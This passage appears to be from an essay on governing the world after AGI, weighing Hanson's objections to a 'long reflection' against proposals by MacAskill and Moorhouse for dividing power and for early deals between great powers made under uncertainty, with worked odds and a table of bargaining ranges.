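Hanson worries that a body strong enough to regulate competition could impose its own values, and the same worry applies to any power that protects a long reflection. In the Overcoming Bias post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, he observes that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war.

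Even a ban on settling the stars would need strong enforcement to last. Suppose 100 states could launch settlers, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any century. The chance that none of them does is 37% over one century and practically zero over 10,000 years.

Hanson also doubts that a long reflection would end. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. If 100 groups each had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.6%.

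Toby Ord's version would need less power, because he favours only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A defender could add that the ban need not cover every change that is hard to reverse. Cities, laws and customs could keep changing while nobody sent self-copying machines to other galaxies. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. His objection is therefore very strong against stopping all irreversible change for 10,000 years, but much weaker against a 20-year ban on claims in space.

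MacAskill's main safeguard is to divide power. When Wiblin asked how this fitted with Forethought's plans for an international AGI project, MacAskill admitted "a huge tension", but said that the likely alternative was a project run by the United States alone, and that several democracies were unlikely all to become authoritarian. If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least three would do so would be about 6%. But the chances wouldn't be independent if the same AI-driven upheaval threatened all five.

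A safe reflection might still reach bad conclusions. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum essay, argues that in war, trade and engineering, people suffer for believing falsehoods. Without these pressures, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or made believers look good. Without economic growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, so they might use moral arguments mainly to demand a larger share.

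On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that good moral arguments influence what people believe, but only weakly, and that the purpose of the long reflection is to give them time to persuade people. The essay's criticism also assumes that MacAskill proposed a halt to growth, which its author admits is not clearly what he meant. Competition is a poor test of moral beliefs, since the slave trade was profitable for centuries.

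### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

*Law-Following AI 3* suggested that two leading nations could agree to split the economic gains from AGI instead of racing to build it. Forethought's later *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, explains why the great powers might have to agree early, while the outcome is still uncertain. In the same way, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but not once it has struck.

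Suppose two powers, A and B, each have an even chance of becoming dominant. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Moorhouse assumes that each power values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. An even split would guarantee each power 5,000.

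More generally, a power with a probability p of winning should accept any guaranteed amount above

$$10^{4p}$$

The table shows what happens as A pulls ahead.

| A's chance of dominance | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Delaying a deal reduces the gain from it even if nobody knows whom the delay will favour. If the odds are even today but one side will have a 90% chance next year, waiting cuts the gain from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side it is. Both sides would still accept an even split until one side's chance passes about 92%.

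These gains depend heavily on how the powers value resources. A power that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from the deal, because the gamble and the even split both give it about 5,000 units on average. A government that mainly wanted its citizens to be safe and rich would probably take the deal, but a movement that wanted to spread its way of life to as many stars as possible might not. Even that movement would prefer the deal if racing carried a 10% risk of leaving both sides with nothing, since the gamble would then average 4,500 units.

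The two sides must also roughly agree about the odds. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units.

Individuals could make similar deals about moral questions. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether it is correct. Each will have 50 units of resources either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, while the good Ava expects to do nearly doubles. But they would need an arbiter, perhaps an AI they both trusted, and if it judged the theory wrongly, the resources would go to the wrong person.

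People might also sell their future resources too cheaply. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual resources, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise at the time.

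### Who would enforce the deal

No court can force a superpower to honour a deal and give up half of what it could take, in the way that courts can make an insurer pay. Each side would gain the most from breaking the deal once it was confident of winning. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither ever gained a decisive lead and each could punish small violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences for a similar reason, since a country that remains vulnerable to retaliation has less to gain from attacking. Growing in step would fail as a safeguard if one side could secretly build a decisive technology.

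AI-enforced treaties might make promises more credible, for example through a jointly built army that obeyed only the agreement. But such an army would be the kind of central power that worries Hanson, so early deals don't avoid his objection. An army that only protected a division of resources would, however, have less reason to interfere with how people lived.

The enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect. On Moorhouse's assumptions, a power that expects to be left with 1 unit if the deal fails still does better with an even split than with the original gamble if the split has more than a 54% chance of holding. He is unsure whether such a deal is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

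Commenters on the forum summary *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) proposed different agreements. OscarD wanted the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together, which would weigh both countries' values and remove the need to police a border between them. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

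### Whether the parties may bind everyone else

Moorhouse's basic argument is that voluntary deals benefit the people who make them "and nobody else is hurt". That may be true of Ava and Ben, but a deal between the United States and China could hurt people in other countries, who make up about four-fifths of the world's population. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic to divide newly discovered lands, before either knew what lay on each side. The treaty helped them avoid a war, but they hadn't asked the people who lived in those lands, and other European powers ignored it.

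*AGI and World Government* argues that including everyone matters less than avoiding a single ruler. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a change of eight powers of ten, whereas including all eight billion adds only one or two more. Even including everyone alive would leave out most beings whose interests count, because they haven't been born yet, and many may not be human. This argument concerns how many different values would have influence, and it gives the people left out no reason to consent. In Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), Schliesser objects to legislating without the consent of living or future people, and his objection also applies to a treaty that leaves people out.

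The parties could bind later generations less tightly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on the forum summary, suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people to interpret them fairly. This would leave room to correct mistakes, but a dominant country could also more easily interpret vague principles in its own favour.

The two powers could also be generous to everyone else. In Moorhouse's example with even odds, they could reserve 5,000 units for the rest of the world and keep 2,500 each, which is still 25 times what the gamble is worth to either of them. They might not offer this unasked, but Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the advanced chipmaking process. These countries could demand a share for others while AI developers still depend on them.
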